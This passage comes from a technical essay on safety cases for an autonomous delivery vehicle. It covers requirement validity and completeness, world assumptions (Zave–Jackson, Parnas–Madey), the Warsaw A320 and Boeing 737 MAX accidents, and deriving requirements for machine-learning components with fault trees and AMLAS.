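Bloomfield and colleagues accept that well-defined, complete and valid may overlap, but argue that a safety case needs all three. One way to test this is to take a good set of requirements and spoil one condition at a time:

| Change to the delivery vehicle's requirements | Well-defined? | Complete? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Detect pedestrians reliably" replaces R1. | No | Yes | Depends on the reading |
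| No requirement covers reversing. | Yes | No | Disputed |
| R1 says 5 m, but stopping takes 6.7 m. | Yes | Yes | No |

The bottom row shows most clearly that validity is a separate condition from the other two. Two testers would agree on whether a detector reports before 5 m, and every hazard has a requirement, but a vehicle can meet every requirement and still injure people regularly.

In the top row, the hazard of hitting a pedestrian still has a requirement, so the set has no gap. But whether that requirement is valid depends on what "reliably" means. If it means 9,999 in 10,000, the risk is half the limit, as before. If it means 99 in 100, a fleet of 100 vehicles would produce 100 late reports a day and seriously injure someone about every 20 days, 50 times as often as the limit allows. The team therefore has to make the requirements well-defined before it can judge whether they are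 valid.

The doubts that experts raised in Bloomfield and colleagues' workshops overlap too. Of the 18 listed, 11 bear on validity, but only 3 of those bear on validity alone. These are that a human operator may defer too readily to the machine's decision, that nobody may be able to find practicable design controls for a learned component, and that nobody may be able to find practicable operator controls for one.

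### Can a valid set leave out a hazard?

The middle row raises a harder problem. Suppose no requirement covers reversing, so the vehicle backs into and seriously injures someone once in every 2 million encounters, five times the limit. Meeting the requirements then does not make the risk tolerable, so by the narrow definition the set is invalid as well as incomplete. The same is true of any missing requirement that leaves the total risk too high. Yet Bloomfield and colleagues write that "a set of requirements can be valid but incomplete".

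If a valid set of requirements is one that makes the total risk acceptable, then it is already sufficient. SC1 would follow from validity alone, and the other two conditions would only be ways of checking it.

One solution is to judge each requirement individually. R1 is valid if meeting it is enough to control the hazard of hitting people in front, and the cyclist requirement is valid if the same holds for cyclists. Every requirement in a set can then be valid even though the set is incomplete because it omits reversing, as Bloomfield and colleagues say. In his 2015 report on aircraft software, Rushby splits a similar claim, that the software requirements correctly represent the system requirements, into three parts: nothing is left out, what is included is correct, and nothing extraneous is added.

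Checking each hazard separately can miss the total risk, however. Suppose the vehicle has four hazards, and each causes one serious injury in 20 million encounters. Each is within the limit of one in 10 million, but together they cause one in 5 million, which is twice the limit. Requirements can also conflict. If the engineers make the detector more sensitive to reduce late reports, it will probably raise more false alarms, and the vehicle will brake unexpectedly in front of cars. Carson's phrase "correct set of correct requirements" covers both the individual requirements and the set as a whole.

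Alternatively, validity could concern only the hazards the team has identified. The requirements would be valid if they made the known risks acceptable, and incomplete if an unknown hazard remained. This reading fits normal risk assessment, which cannot include a hazard nobody has thought of. But it doesn't fit Bloomfield and colleagues' completeness test, which compares the requirements with the identified hazards. Both checks should fail if reversing is an identified hazard with no requirement, but both will pass if nobody has identified it.

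As worded, their sentence is also true of omissions that barely affect the risk. They measure completeness partly against laws and principles that are not about safety, so a set of requirements that omits a duty to delete street recordings could be incomplete while the risk stays acceptable. But that kind of gap gives little reason to doubt SC1 and matters less to a safety case than a dangerous one.

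Judging each requirement separately is the most useful way to divide the review, provided that someone is also responsible for adding up the risk, because every specialist can be right about one part while the total is still too high. A brake engineer can check that 8 m is far enough, a hazard specialist can look for rows without a tick, and a risk analyst can compare the total with the limit.

The choice also affects any calculation of confidence. Suppose assessors have confidence 0.90 that the set has no dangerous gaps and 0.85 that the set as a whole makes the risk acceptable. A set with a dangerous gap cannot make the risk acceptable, so the second claim implies the first, and confidence that both are true is 0.85. Multiplying the two figures would give 0.77, which counts the doubt about gaps twice. Multiplying could be reasonable if the second figure referred only to whether the individual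 requirements were right.

For a learned component, Bloomfield and colleagues rely on the overlap. They say that considering all the component's hazardous contributions and mitigations will ensure validity at this level. That is enough only if "considering" them includes checking the numbers. A team that wrote 5 m had considered the hazard of hitting a pedestrian but got the distance wrong.

### A circular definition of "acceptably safe"

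Whichever reading the team adopts, it needs a level of risk to compare with. Bloomfield and colleagues define a system as acceptably safe when it has met all its safety-related requirements well enough for the duty holders to sign off, but this definition does not by itself set that level.

With this definition, SC1 becomes "any vehicle that meets its requirements has met its requirements, and the duty holders can sign off". Apart from the sign-off, this is true of every set of requirements, including the one with the 5 m requirement. It is even true of an empty set, because a vehicle with no requirements has met all of them, so the argument gives no reason to believe that the vehicle is safe.

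The definition is not circular if "all safety-related requirements" means the ones the vehicle ought to have, whether or not anyone has written them down. But then the team has to know which requirements those are, which is what SC1 was supposed to establish.

The defender could also point to the sign-off, since a duty holder is free to refuse. That adds no new information if the duty holder signs because the vehicle has met its requirements. Comparing the expected injuries with a limit before signing does add information, but then the limit justifies the decision.

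Another option is to make acceptable risk one of the requirements, as Bloomfield and colleagues do in one of their samples. SC1 is then true by its wording, but C2 becomes harder to show because nobody can test that requirement directly.

Bloomfield and colleagues were writing for British defence, where named people have to accept the risk, and their definition describes how that decision works. They also say that it "typically" includes showing that the risk is tolerable and ALARP. Changing "typically" to "always" would remove the circularity, as long as the limit on risk did not depend on the requirements.

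That independence is easy to lose. Suppose the detector reports late in testing once in 1,000 encounters instead of once in 10,000, so the expected rate is one serious injury in 2 million encounters. If the engineers could choose the limit after seeing this result, they could declare that rate tolerable, rewrite R1 to allow one late report in 1,000 encounters and call the new requirement valid. Any detector could pass this way. Someone other than the developers should therefore set the limit, preferably before testing starts.

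### Who sets the limit, and what if the public disagrees?

Rushby writes that regulators, insurers and other stakeholders generally set the threshold for acceptable risk, considering the objective threat and the public's perception of it. For large commercial aircraft, US regulations sort failure conditions into five categories by the harm they could cause. The worst category, catastrophic, covers conditions that would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. Such conditions must be so unlikely that nobody expects one to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type.

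FAA guidance suggests a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour as an aid to judging whether a catastrophic failure condition is improbable enough. If all the aircraft of one type together fly 100 million hours, the expected number of occurrences of a failure condition with that probability is 0.1. For the next most severe category, the figure is one in 10 million per flight hour. The regulations also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. The regulator sets these limits, though the maker of an aircraft system can argue about whether the system meets them.

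Autonomous vehicles have less history to draw on. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest using approved risk matrices for the different groups of people affected, along with evidence from public debate and research on how much risk people will tolerate from autonomous systems. They add that society may tolerate less risk from these systems than from traditional ones. Developers would then have to meet stringent levels of assurance, which might be difficult.

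The public's tolerance of a risk does not follow the number of deaths it causes. According to Rushby, in a typical year in the United States, medical errors kill over 400,000 people, road accidents kill 35,000, and aircraft crashes and nuclear accidents kill none. He attributes much of the public's concern to a "dread factor", which is higher when an event affects many people at once, when people do not choose to be exposed, and when they cannot control what happens. A delivery vehicle would rarely injure many people at once, but the pedestrians around it have not chosen the risk and cannot control the vehicle.

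If tolerance falls, requirements can become invalid without any change to the vehicle. Suppose a similar vehicle injures a child in another town, and the authorities tighten the limit from one serious injury in 10 million encounters to one in 100 million. The delivery vehicle causes one in 20 million, or one in 40 million with the second camera, so it now exceeds the limit either way. The detector still meets R1, and its test results are still correct, but R1 is no longer strict enough.

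The engineers could tighten R1 to one late report in 50,000 encounters, but supporting that claim would take about 150,000 encounters without a late report, or about four years of driving for one vehicle. Driving more slowly might be more practical. At 3 m/s, the vehicle stops in 3 × 0.5 + 3²/6 = 3 m, so a report at 8 m leaves 5 m to spare, and many reports that are late under R1 would still leave room to stop. The team would have to estimate the injury rate again for the lower speed, and the company would have to accept slower deliveries.

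It is debatable whether the authorities should follow public opinion in this way. Suppose human-driven vans seriously injure one pedestrian in 5 million encounters. Replacing them with vehicles that injure one in 20 million would prevent three-quarters of these injuries, but the new limit would keep the vehicles off the road. People who care mainly about the number of injuries will think the limit is too strict. Others will reply that the company profits from the vehicles while pedestrians bear the risk, so pedestrians should have a say even if the vehicles are safer on average.

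Bloomfield and colleagues mention a possible compromise, in which people accept a temporarily higher risk in return for a long-term benefit. The engineers can estimate the risk and the benefit, but they have no special authority to accept this compromise on behalf of the people in the street. The engineers can record the limit next to R1, with its date and the name of the body that set it. If the authorities later change the limit, the company will know which requirements to check again.

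## Assumptions about the world that connect requirements to safety

R1 also depends on the road surface. On a dry street, the vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² and stops in about 6.7 m, so a report at 8 m comes early enough. On ice, where the tyres can manage only 1 m/s², the stopping distance is

5 × 0.5 + 5²/(2 × 1) = 2.5 + 12.5 = 15 m.

Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian at exactly 8 m on an icy morning. The vehicle covers 2.5 m before it starts to brake and has 5.5 m left, so it hits the pedestrian at √(5² − 2 × 1 × 5.5), or about 3.7 m/s, even though the detector has met R1. The full wording of R1 excludes snow, but a street can be icy when it isn't snowing.

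The engineers chose 8 m assuming that the tyres would grip, but they did not write this assumption down. It is a world assumption, which is a statement about the environment, including the people in it, that must be true for meeting the requirement to produce the safety property.

### Specification, world and effect

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, gave the standard account of this dependence in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They divide the statements that matter to a project into three sets:

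- **R** describes the effect that people want in the world.
- **S**, the specification, describes what the machine must do.
- **K** describes the world itself.

University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary that takes its definitions from the paper, explains the difference by grammatical mood. Statements in K are indicative, because they describe the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. Statements in R and S are optative, because they express what people would like to be true. The three sets have to satisfy

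K, S ⊢ R,

where ⊢ means that one can prove what is on its right from what is on its left. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

In the safety-case pattern of Bloomfield and colleagues, R is the set of requirements that the detector has to meet, whereas in Zave and Jackson's formula it is the effect that those requirements are supposed to bring about. R1 therefore belongs to S in that formula.

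| Zave and Jackson | Delivery vehicle | Safety-case pattern |
|---|---|---|
| R, the desired effect | The vehicle stops before it reaches a person. | Part of what "safe enough" means in C1 |
| S, the specification | R1 and its companion requirements | The requirement set that C2 mentions |
| K, knowledge of the world | The tyres grip the road. | The world assumptions behind SC1 |
| The proof of R from K and S | The stopping-distance calculation | The reasoning that supports SC1 |

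SC1 refers to K only in the words "on this vehicle and in this town centre". Writing the proof out in full shows how much those words have to cover. The stopping-distance calculation uses three statements:

- **K1.** The vehicle travels at no more than 5 m/s.
- **K2.** It starts to brake within 0.5 s of a report.
- **K3.** It then slows at 3 m/s² or more.

Together they keep the stopping distance to the familiar 6.7 m, so it seems to follow that the vehicle stops in time.

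It doesn't follow, because the person may be walking towards the vehicle. Stopping takes about 2.2 s, and in that time someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 3 m. The two would need 9.7 m between them, and the vehicle would still be moving at about 2.1 m/s when they met. The proof needs another premise:

- **K4.** The person approaches the vehicle at no more than 0.6 m/s.

Reviewers of R1 could easily miss K4, because they are likely to picture the pedestrian standing still. Even with K4, the proof covers only encounters in which the detector reports in time. The team still needs the injury figures for the 1 in 10,000 encounters in which it may not.

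The programmers are unlikely to notice that K3 fails on ice. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes a specification as giving enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. People who write detection software therefore don't have to study tyres, but somebody else has to check K. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of published research, finds that validating requirements depends heavily on knowledge of the environment. The right person to check K3 might be a local bus driver who knows which streets freeze first.

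Once the engineers know about the ice, they can repair the proof in several ways. They can change S to require a report at 16 m, if the camera sees well enough at that distance. They can limit the vehicle to 3 m/s on ice, which reduces the stopping distance to 3 × 0.5 + 3²/2 = 6 m. Or they can keep the vehicle in its depot whenever the streets may be icy, so that K3 stays true wherever it drives. The last two repairs depend on knowing when there is ice. If the company relies on a thermometer at the depot, it also assumes that no street on the route is colder than the depot.

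### Assumptions that contradict each other

Zave and Jackson also require K and S to be consistent, meaning that all their statements could be true together. If they are inconsistent, a proof of R is worthless, because any statement can be proved from contradictory premises.

Suppose the brake team writes that the vehicle always slows at 3 m/s² or more. Call this statement p. The operations team, which is planning winter deliveries, writes that the vehicle sometimes slows at only 1 m/s², which implies that p is false. Let q be "the vehicle never hits anyone". The proof of q takes four lines:

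1. p is true, according to the brake team.
2. Therefore "p or q" is true, because one true part is enough.
3. p is false, according to the operations team.
4. Since "p or q" is true and p is false, q is true.

Each step is logically valid, so a reviewer who checked only whether R follows from K and S would find nothing wrong. But the same four lines could be used to prove any claim, including a false one. In practice, nobody would write out this argument, but two teams can easily put contradictory statements in separate documents, and a later author can then cite whichever one is convenient.

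The team can show that K and S are consistent by pointing to one situation in which every statement holds, such as a recorded trip on a dry afternoon. This does not show that K is true in general. On the icy morning, K3 was false even though K1 to K4 were consistent.

### Four variables

Engineers can look for missing assumptions by following information from the street into the computer and back out again. Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, give names to four kinds of quantity along the way:

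| Variable | Meaning | Delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored (m) | A quantity in the world that the system should measure | The true distance to the person |
| Input (i) | A value that the computer receives | The brightness of each pixel |
| Output (o) | A value that the computer sends | The brake command |
| Controlled (c) | A quantity in the world that the system should influence | The vehicle's speed |

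Five relations connect these variables. IN describes which inputs the sensors can produce for given monitored quantities, and OUT describes what the brakes and other output devices do with a given output. SOF describes the software. NAT, short for nature, describes which combinations of monitored and controlled quantities the environment allows, and REQ describes which combinations the system should allow. The software is acceptable if, for all values of the four variables over time,

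IN(m, i) ∧ SOF(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) ∧ NAT(m, c) ⇒ REQ(m, c).

This is K, S ⊢ R with K divided into IN, OUT and NAT. SOF corresponds to S and REQ to R. *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde's review of Jackson's work, also describes the two frameworks as closely related.

Dividing K in this way helps engineers find assumptions that could fail. R1 refers to a person and a distance, but the software receives only pixels. For IN, engineers therefore ask when the pixels would fail to show a person who is there, for example because the sun is low or the camera has slipped in its bracket. For OUT, they ask whether a command for full braking still produces full braking when the brakes are hot. Ice comes under NAT, because the brakes work properly and the road limits how quickly the vehicle can slow down.

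Parnas and Madey also define requirements as feasible when, for every situation that can arise, REQ permits at least one response that NAT also permits. A requirement to stop within 5 m would be infeasible, since a vehicle that slows at 3 m/s² needs 6.7 m.

Parnas and Madey point out that, under their definition of acceptable software, any behaviour counts as acceptable whenever IN, OUT or NAT is false. If the engineers' version of NAT leaves out ice, software that accelerates on ice would be acceptable. In many cases the rule is reasonable, because nobody can expect software to stop a vehicle whose brakes have fallen off. But developers can also satisfy it by choosing assumptions that exclude the difficult situations.

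As a remedy, Parnas and Madey suggest writing additional "fail-soft" versions of the relations, which assume less about the world and demand less of the system. The software must satisfy all the versions. The main version for the delivery vehicle might assume braking at 3 m/s² and require the vehicle to stop in time from 5 m/s. A fail-soft version might assume only 1 m/s² and require the software to limit the speed to 3 m/s once a sensor indicates poor grip.

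### Warsaw, 1993

Parnas and Madey note that systems frequently cannot measure the quantity that people care about and have to measure a related one. The designers of the Airbus A320 faced this problem when they had to establish whether the aircraft had landed. Its ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift, and its thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Both help the aircraft to stop on a runway, but both are dangerous in flight, so the designers locked them until the sensors indicated ground contact. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

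- **Ground spoilers:** either the struts of both main landing gears are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheel speed is above 72 knots at both main landing gears.
- **Thrust reversers:** the struts of both main landing gears are compressed.

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 approached Warsaw in heavy rain with 70 people on board. Other crews had reported windshear, an abrupt change in the wind, so the pilots flew about 20 knots faster than usual, as their airline's manual allowed. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. But the wind had shifted, and at touchdown the plane had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10.

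The right landing gear touched the runway 770 m from its start. The wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight, and the left gear did not come down firmly until nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. Until then, the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the pilots could not override the lock. The wheel brakes took effect about 13 seconds after the first touch, according to RVS's *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*. (The commission's account of the wheel brakes is inconsistent. Its narrative ties them to a wheel speed of 72 knots, but its system description gives a threshold of 0.8 of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.) The aircraft ran off the end of the 2,800 m runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died.

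The design depended on two assumptions about the sensors. The first was that the aircraft would be on the ground whenever they indicated a landing, since otherwise the spoilers could deploy in flight. Nothing at Warsaw contradicts this assumption. The second was that the sensors would promptly indicate a landing whenever the aircraft was on the ground, and at Warsaw they failed to do so for nine seconds. The wheel-speed condition could have released the spoilers without the strut condition, but the landing kept the load off the left strut and also kept that strut's wheels from spinning up. The commission found the aircraft serviceable, so checking the software against its specification would have revealed no fault.

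By a rough calculation, the aircraft would have stopped about 200 m before the end of the runway without the delay. Once both gears were down, it slowed at about 2.1 m/s² on average. At that rate from the first touch, when its ground speed was 170 knots (87.5 m/s), it would have needed 87.5²/(2 × 2.1), or about 1,820 m, to stop. This estimate is optimistic, because the wings carry more of the weight at higher speeds and the tyres were probably sliding on a film of water throughout.

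The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, rather than the braking logic. The chief one was to continue a landing that was too fast and too far along the runway when they could still have climbed away and tried again. The Commission added that the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operating manual had affected the crew's actions, and asked the manufacturer to study an emergency override. Both judgements seem fair. The crew could have avoided the accident, but pilots often touch down on one wheel first in a crosswind, so the designers had reason to expect their assumption to fail sometimes, though rarely for as long as nine seconds.

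### The Boeing 737 MAX

K4, the assumption about how fast a pedestrian approaches, differs in kind from K3 because people can decide to behave otherwise. Van Lamsweerde calls such assumptions expectations. They prescribe behaviour that the machine cannot enforce, such as "the driver presses the accelerator when he wants to start". He contrasts them with domain hypotheses, such as "nobody uses a handbrake below −50°", and with laws of nature, which hold without exception. Expectations may require measures such as written procedures for the people concerned.

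Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on an assumption about pilots. The aircraft's MCAS function could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It used a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a false reading activated MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

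Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It assumed that the pilots would recognise the movement, counter it at once with the normal controls and follow a procedure they already knew. On that assumption, it classified the hazard in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it had not simulated the false sensor reading that could set MCAS off. In the accidents, the false reading also triggered a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to make sense of these warnings while the nose kept dropping.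 The NTSB found that their responses did not match Boeing's assumptions, and concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots. It recommended that Boeing revisit the 737 MAX assessments that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly.

The NTSB was reviewing how Boeing had assessed the hazard, while the Indonesian and Ethiopian authorities investigated the crashes. Its finding is consistent with the fact that a different crew experienced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. But the safety argument depended on practically every crew coping with the fault and all the warnings it would produce.

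The delivery company could make a similar mistake with K4 by staging encounters with its own employees, who would know that a vehicle was coming and would probably stop walking. To learn how residents behave, it would have to observe them while they are carrying shopping or reading their phones. It could do this safely by running the vehicle at walking pace with someone on board who can brake.

### Recording and testing assumptions

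Bloomfield and colleagues define an assumption as a claim that someone asserts as true without justification. A team can record it in the safety case alongside the other claims and treat the possibility that it is wrong as a defeater. It helps to record how far the assumption can be wrong before the argument fails. An invented register for the delivery vehicle might look like this:

| Assumption | Value in the calculation | Limit at which 8 m is still enough | How to check it | Review after |
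|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1. Speed | 5 m/s | 5.5 m/s | Compare the speedometer with satellite positions. | New wheels or software |
| K2. Delay before braking | 0.5 s | 0.76 s | Log the time from each report to the start of braking. | A new brake controller |
| K3. Braking | 3 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² | Make hard test stops on an empty street. | Frost, worn tyres or heavier loads |
| K4. Speed of an approaching person | 0 m/s | 0.6 m/s | Measure it in street recordings. | Six months, or a new school on the route |

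Each limit holds only if the other three quantities keep the values in the second column. Suppose brake wear reduces deceleration to 2.5 m/s² and a software update lengthens the delay to 0.65 s. Both figures are within their limits, but the vehicle now needs 5 × 0.65 + 25/(2 × 2.5) = 8.25 m to stop. If separate teams monitor the brakes and the software, each may report that its own assumption holds. Someone should therefore also check the total stopping distance.

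K3 is also hard to monitor. An ordinary stop at 1 m/s² shows only that the road could supply at least that much grip. The vehicle has to brake hard to test whether the road could supply 2.3 m/s². It could make a hard test stop at the start of each round, but the result would apply only to that stretch of road at that time of day, and a shaded corner might still be icy. A simple precaution is to limit the vehicle to 3 m/s whenever the temperature is near freezing. This will slow many deliveries on days without ice, but the company can estimate the delays in advance.

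How often to check depends on how quickly an assumption can fail. Tyres wear over months, so a weekly test would give the company time to replace them, especially if it acts at 2.6 m/s² instead of waiting for 2.3 m/s². Ice can form within an hour, so a weekly test would be useless against it.

### How assumptions expire

An assumption can be true when the vehicle enters service and false a year later. Van Lamsweerde observes that assumptions tend to be more volatile than other statements as the world changes. Sometimes the change has nothing to do with the machine, as when the town replaces asphalt with smooth paving that is slippery in the rain.

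In other cases, the machine changes how people behave. Van Lamsweerde advises engineers to anticipate such changes, for example how drivers will act once they have got used to an automated handbrake. In the delivery vehicle's first month, residents might keep well away from it. Once they learn that it always stops, they may walk straight at it, and children may make a game of it. Suppose the share of encounters in which someone approaches faster than 0.6 m/s rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. For a fleet with 10,000 encounters a day, that means one such encounter every day instead of one every 100 days, with no change in the detector's test results. Many would end harmlessly because the detector reports the person well before 8 m, but R1 doesn't require it to.

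For this reason, an entry in the register needs a review date as well as a list of events that trigger a review. Habits change gradually, so no single event would prompt anyone to look at K4 again. If the date passes without a review, SC1 loses part of its support, even if K4 is still true. The company should decide beforehand what to do in that case, because it will be under pressure to keep delivering. It could limit the vehicles to 3 m/s until someone has done the review. On a dry street, a vehicle at that speed stops in 3 m and 1.5 s. A person walking towards it covers 2.1 m in that time, so 8 m is ample.

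### A list that is never finished

Zave and Jackson's framework appears to give requirements work a clear end, and Zave writes that it lets a team determine exactly what successful completion means. The team has finished when the requirements (R) follow from the domain knowledge (K) and the specification (S), K and S are consistent, and people who know the environment have checked that every statement in K is true.

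A sceptic would object that no list of assumptions about the real world is ever complete. K3 fails on ice, wet leaves, spilled oil and steep hills, and there will always be another cause nobody has thought of. If so, the company can never honestly claim to have checked K.

One answer is that K3 is a statement about braking and doesn't mention causes, so it is false on oil for the same reason it is false on ice. A team that measures braking can therefore discover that K3 has failed without having listed the cause beforehand. This works well for slow changes such as tyre wear. For sudden changes, the measurement may come too late, and engineers need to know the causes to predict when braking will be poor.

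Writing out a careful proof exposes its gaps, as happened with K4, which is an advantage over brainstorming. But the proof shows only that a premise is needed, and engineers still have to find out whether it is true. In van Lamsweerde's main example, a controller releases a car's handbrake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver wants to leave. Engineers who wrote out the proof would see that it depends on this assumption, but to see that the assumption can fail, they would have to know that the engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts. Jackson suggested limiting the investigation to the subject matter of the problem, and van Lamsweerde uses the air conditioner to show that relevant facts may lie outside it.

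Engineers can also design the system so that a false assumption does less damage, for example with fail-soft requirements, wider margins, or the emergency override that the Warsaw commission proposed. Each has limits. An override adds the assumption that pilots will not use it in the air. Slowing to 3 m/s protects a pedestrian who walks towards the vehicle on a dry street or stands still on an icy one, but not one who walks towards it on ice. On ice, the vehicle needs 6 m and 3.5 s to stop, and the pedestrian covers another 4.9 m in that time.

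These replies only reduce the problem, so some doubt about K will remain when the duty holder has to decide. Bloomfield and colleagues propose evaluating the doubts that come from possibly false assumptions and lowering confidence in the claim accordingly. They describe the method as a research topic and expect that, in many situations, people will have to judge whether the remaining doubts are still significant. That judgement is easier to defend if the register shows which assumptions the team tested and which it adopted without testing.

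## Passing requirements down to a machine-learning component

R1 applies to the whole detector, which consists of a camera, a learned model that marks the people in each image, and a tracker. The tracker is an ordinary program that compares successive images and decides when to send a report to the brakes. The engineers who train the model cannot test it against R1, because R1 concerns whole encounters and the model handles one image at a time. They need a separate requirement for the model, such as "find the person in at least 99% of the test images". Somebody then has to show that a detector whose model meets this requirement also meets R1.

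The safety case therefore needs a side claim at every level:

| Claim | Side claim that connects it to the claim above |
|---|---|
| The vehicle is acceptably safe. | |
| It hits at most one pedestrian per million hours of driving. | One collision per million hours is an acceptable risk in this town. |
| The detector meets R1, and a guard stops the vehicle in nearly all the encounters that the detector misses. | The vehicle hits someone only if the detector and the guard both fail. |
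| The model finds the person in at least 99% of the test images. | With this camera and tracker, any such model gives a detector that meets R1. |

Evidence for one of these side claims does not support the others. For example, a brake engineer can be right that 8 m is far enough even if nobody knows whether 99% of images is enough.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, argue that published safety cases for driverless vehicles leave out the connection between the system and its learned components. Their example comes from the templates of Bloomfield and colleagues, which include one sample claim that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and another that an image-recognition program finds the traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The templates do not explain how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

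### Dividing the risk between two components

The limit of one serious injury in 10 million encounters applies to the whole vehicle. At 10 encounters an hour, 10 million encounters take a million hours. If the engineers cautiously count every collision as a serious injury, they can allow one collision per million hours.

Suppose they fit a guard, which is a radar that brakes by itself when something is close ahead. They also assume, again cautiously, that every late report leads to a collision unless the guard works. Then

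collisions per hour = encounters per hour × chance that the detector misses × chance that the guard fails when it does.

With R1's limit of 1 in 10,000 and a guard that fails 1 time in 1,000, this gives 10 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or one collision per million hours. The engineers could also loosen the detector's limit and tighten the guard's, as long as the product stays the same. Either way, testing the parts separately seems to require far fewer encounters than testing the whole vehicle. About 30,000 encounters without a failure would support the detector's figure and 3,000 the guard's, compared with 30 million for the two together.

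The calculation is correct only if the guard is as reliable in the encounters that the detector misses as it is in all the others. Imagine that 1 encounter in 100 takes place in heavy rain. In the rain, the detector misses 1 person in 100 and the guard fails 1 time in 10, while in better weather neither ever fails. Over all encounters, the detector misses 1 person in 10,000 and the guard fails 1 time in 1,000, so both meet their requirements. But they fail under the same conditions, and the collision rate is

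10 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 per hour.

This is 100 times the limit. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each driving 10 hours a day, would hit someone every 10 days instead of every 1,000 days. Testing the two components separately would not reveal the problem, even if each set of tests included the right share of rain.

The requirement on the guard should therefore be that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 of *the encounters that the detector misses*. This is much harder to test, because the engineers would need about 3,000 such encounters. A detector that just meets R1 would have to go through 30 million encounters to miss that many, so the saving disappears. The engineers could instead collect scenes that the detector is known to miss and stage them for the guard, but they would then have to argue that these scenes resemble the ones the detector will miss in town. Choosing a guard that works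 on a different physical principle also helps. Glare that blinds a camera does not affect a radar, though a loss of power could disable both.

Hawkins and colleagues, in their AMLAS guidance, accept that engineers may require less of a learned component when a conventional one backs it up. They add that a human supervisor may also provide this back-up, but that people tend to trust a machine's output too readily. A supervisor who looks up only when the detector raises an alarm will not notice the people the detector misses.

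### Setting component targets with fault trees

Engineers usually set out this kind of calculation as a fault tree. If two failures must happen together to cause the event above them, they multiply the probabilities, and if either failure is enough, they add them as an approximation. Heavy rain has to appear in the tree as a cause of both failures, or the multiplication will give the wrong answer.

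*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses fault trees to derive targets for learned components. Its safety case begins like that of Bloomfield and colleagues, by replacing the claim that the system is "acceptably safe" with the claim that it satisfies all its safety requirements. It relies on the earlier templates to justify this step. It then needs another side claim, that the fault-tree study was good enough to divide the system's requirements among its components. The paper illustrates how to support this claim but does not develop the full argument.

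Their main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines and power cables. They first applied the guide words of a Hazop study to the data that the object detector passes to the route planner. The entry for "wrong value" lists misclassification as the cause, and the consequences include erratic navigation, an unsafe distance and a collision. They then wrote out the chain of events from the misclassification to the loss of a safe distance, which became one path in a fault tree.

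Given a probability for each basic event, engineers can calculate the probability of the top event. They can also start with a tolerable probability for the top event and try different combinations of probabilities for the events below it until they find one they can achieve. The learned component may need several rounds of retraining before it meets the probability assigned to it.

The tolerable probability at the top of the tree has to come from outside the tree. Dong and colleagues suggest using the average performance of the human divers and remote operators who do the same work, but warn that there may be too few records to calculate it. They urge everyone involved with underwater vehicles to start collecting these records. The delivery company is better placed because it could compare its vehicles with vans driven by people, whose accidents police and insurers record.

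### From the vehicle's terms to the model's

AMLAS divides the way down to the model into two steps. In the first, engineers give the component a share of the system's safety requirements, without considering how anyone will build it. Hawkins and colleagues' example is that when the vehicle is 50 m from a crossing, the component must identify the pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. In the second step, the engineers translate this into terms that apply to images. The example requirements for the model include:

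- The box it draws around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit.
- It places the pedestrian within 5 pixels of the true position.
- It identifies the presence of a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
- It performs as required in all the expected lighting, and whatever the person's pose.

Two claims then support the conclusion that the model does its part. The first is that the model meets the image-level requirements. The second, which is the side claim for this level, is that those requirements are a valid development of the ones the component received.

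The guidance mentions two common ways to check validity. Specialists can review the requirements, or engineers can simulate a system that exactly meets them. Simulation directly searches for a situation that would make the side claim false, in which a model meets its requirements and the vehicle still hits someone. But the engineers have to decide how to distribute the simulated model's permitted errors. The vehicle may never hit anyone if they spread a 7% error rate evenly over all the images, but it may hit people regularly if they concentrate the same errors in 7% of the encounters.

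In AMLAS, "valid" means faithful to the intent of the requirements passed down from the system level. If those are wrong, a faithful translation will be wrong too.

The example also does not show how to get from "50 m from the crossing" to an accuracy of 0.93. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from the earlier study of pedestrian crossings. Salay and colleagues find that study's illustration compelling but see no general method in it for connecting the two levels.

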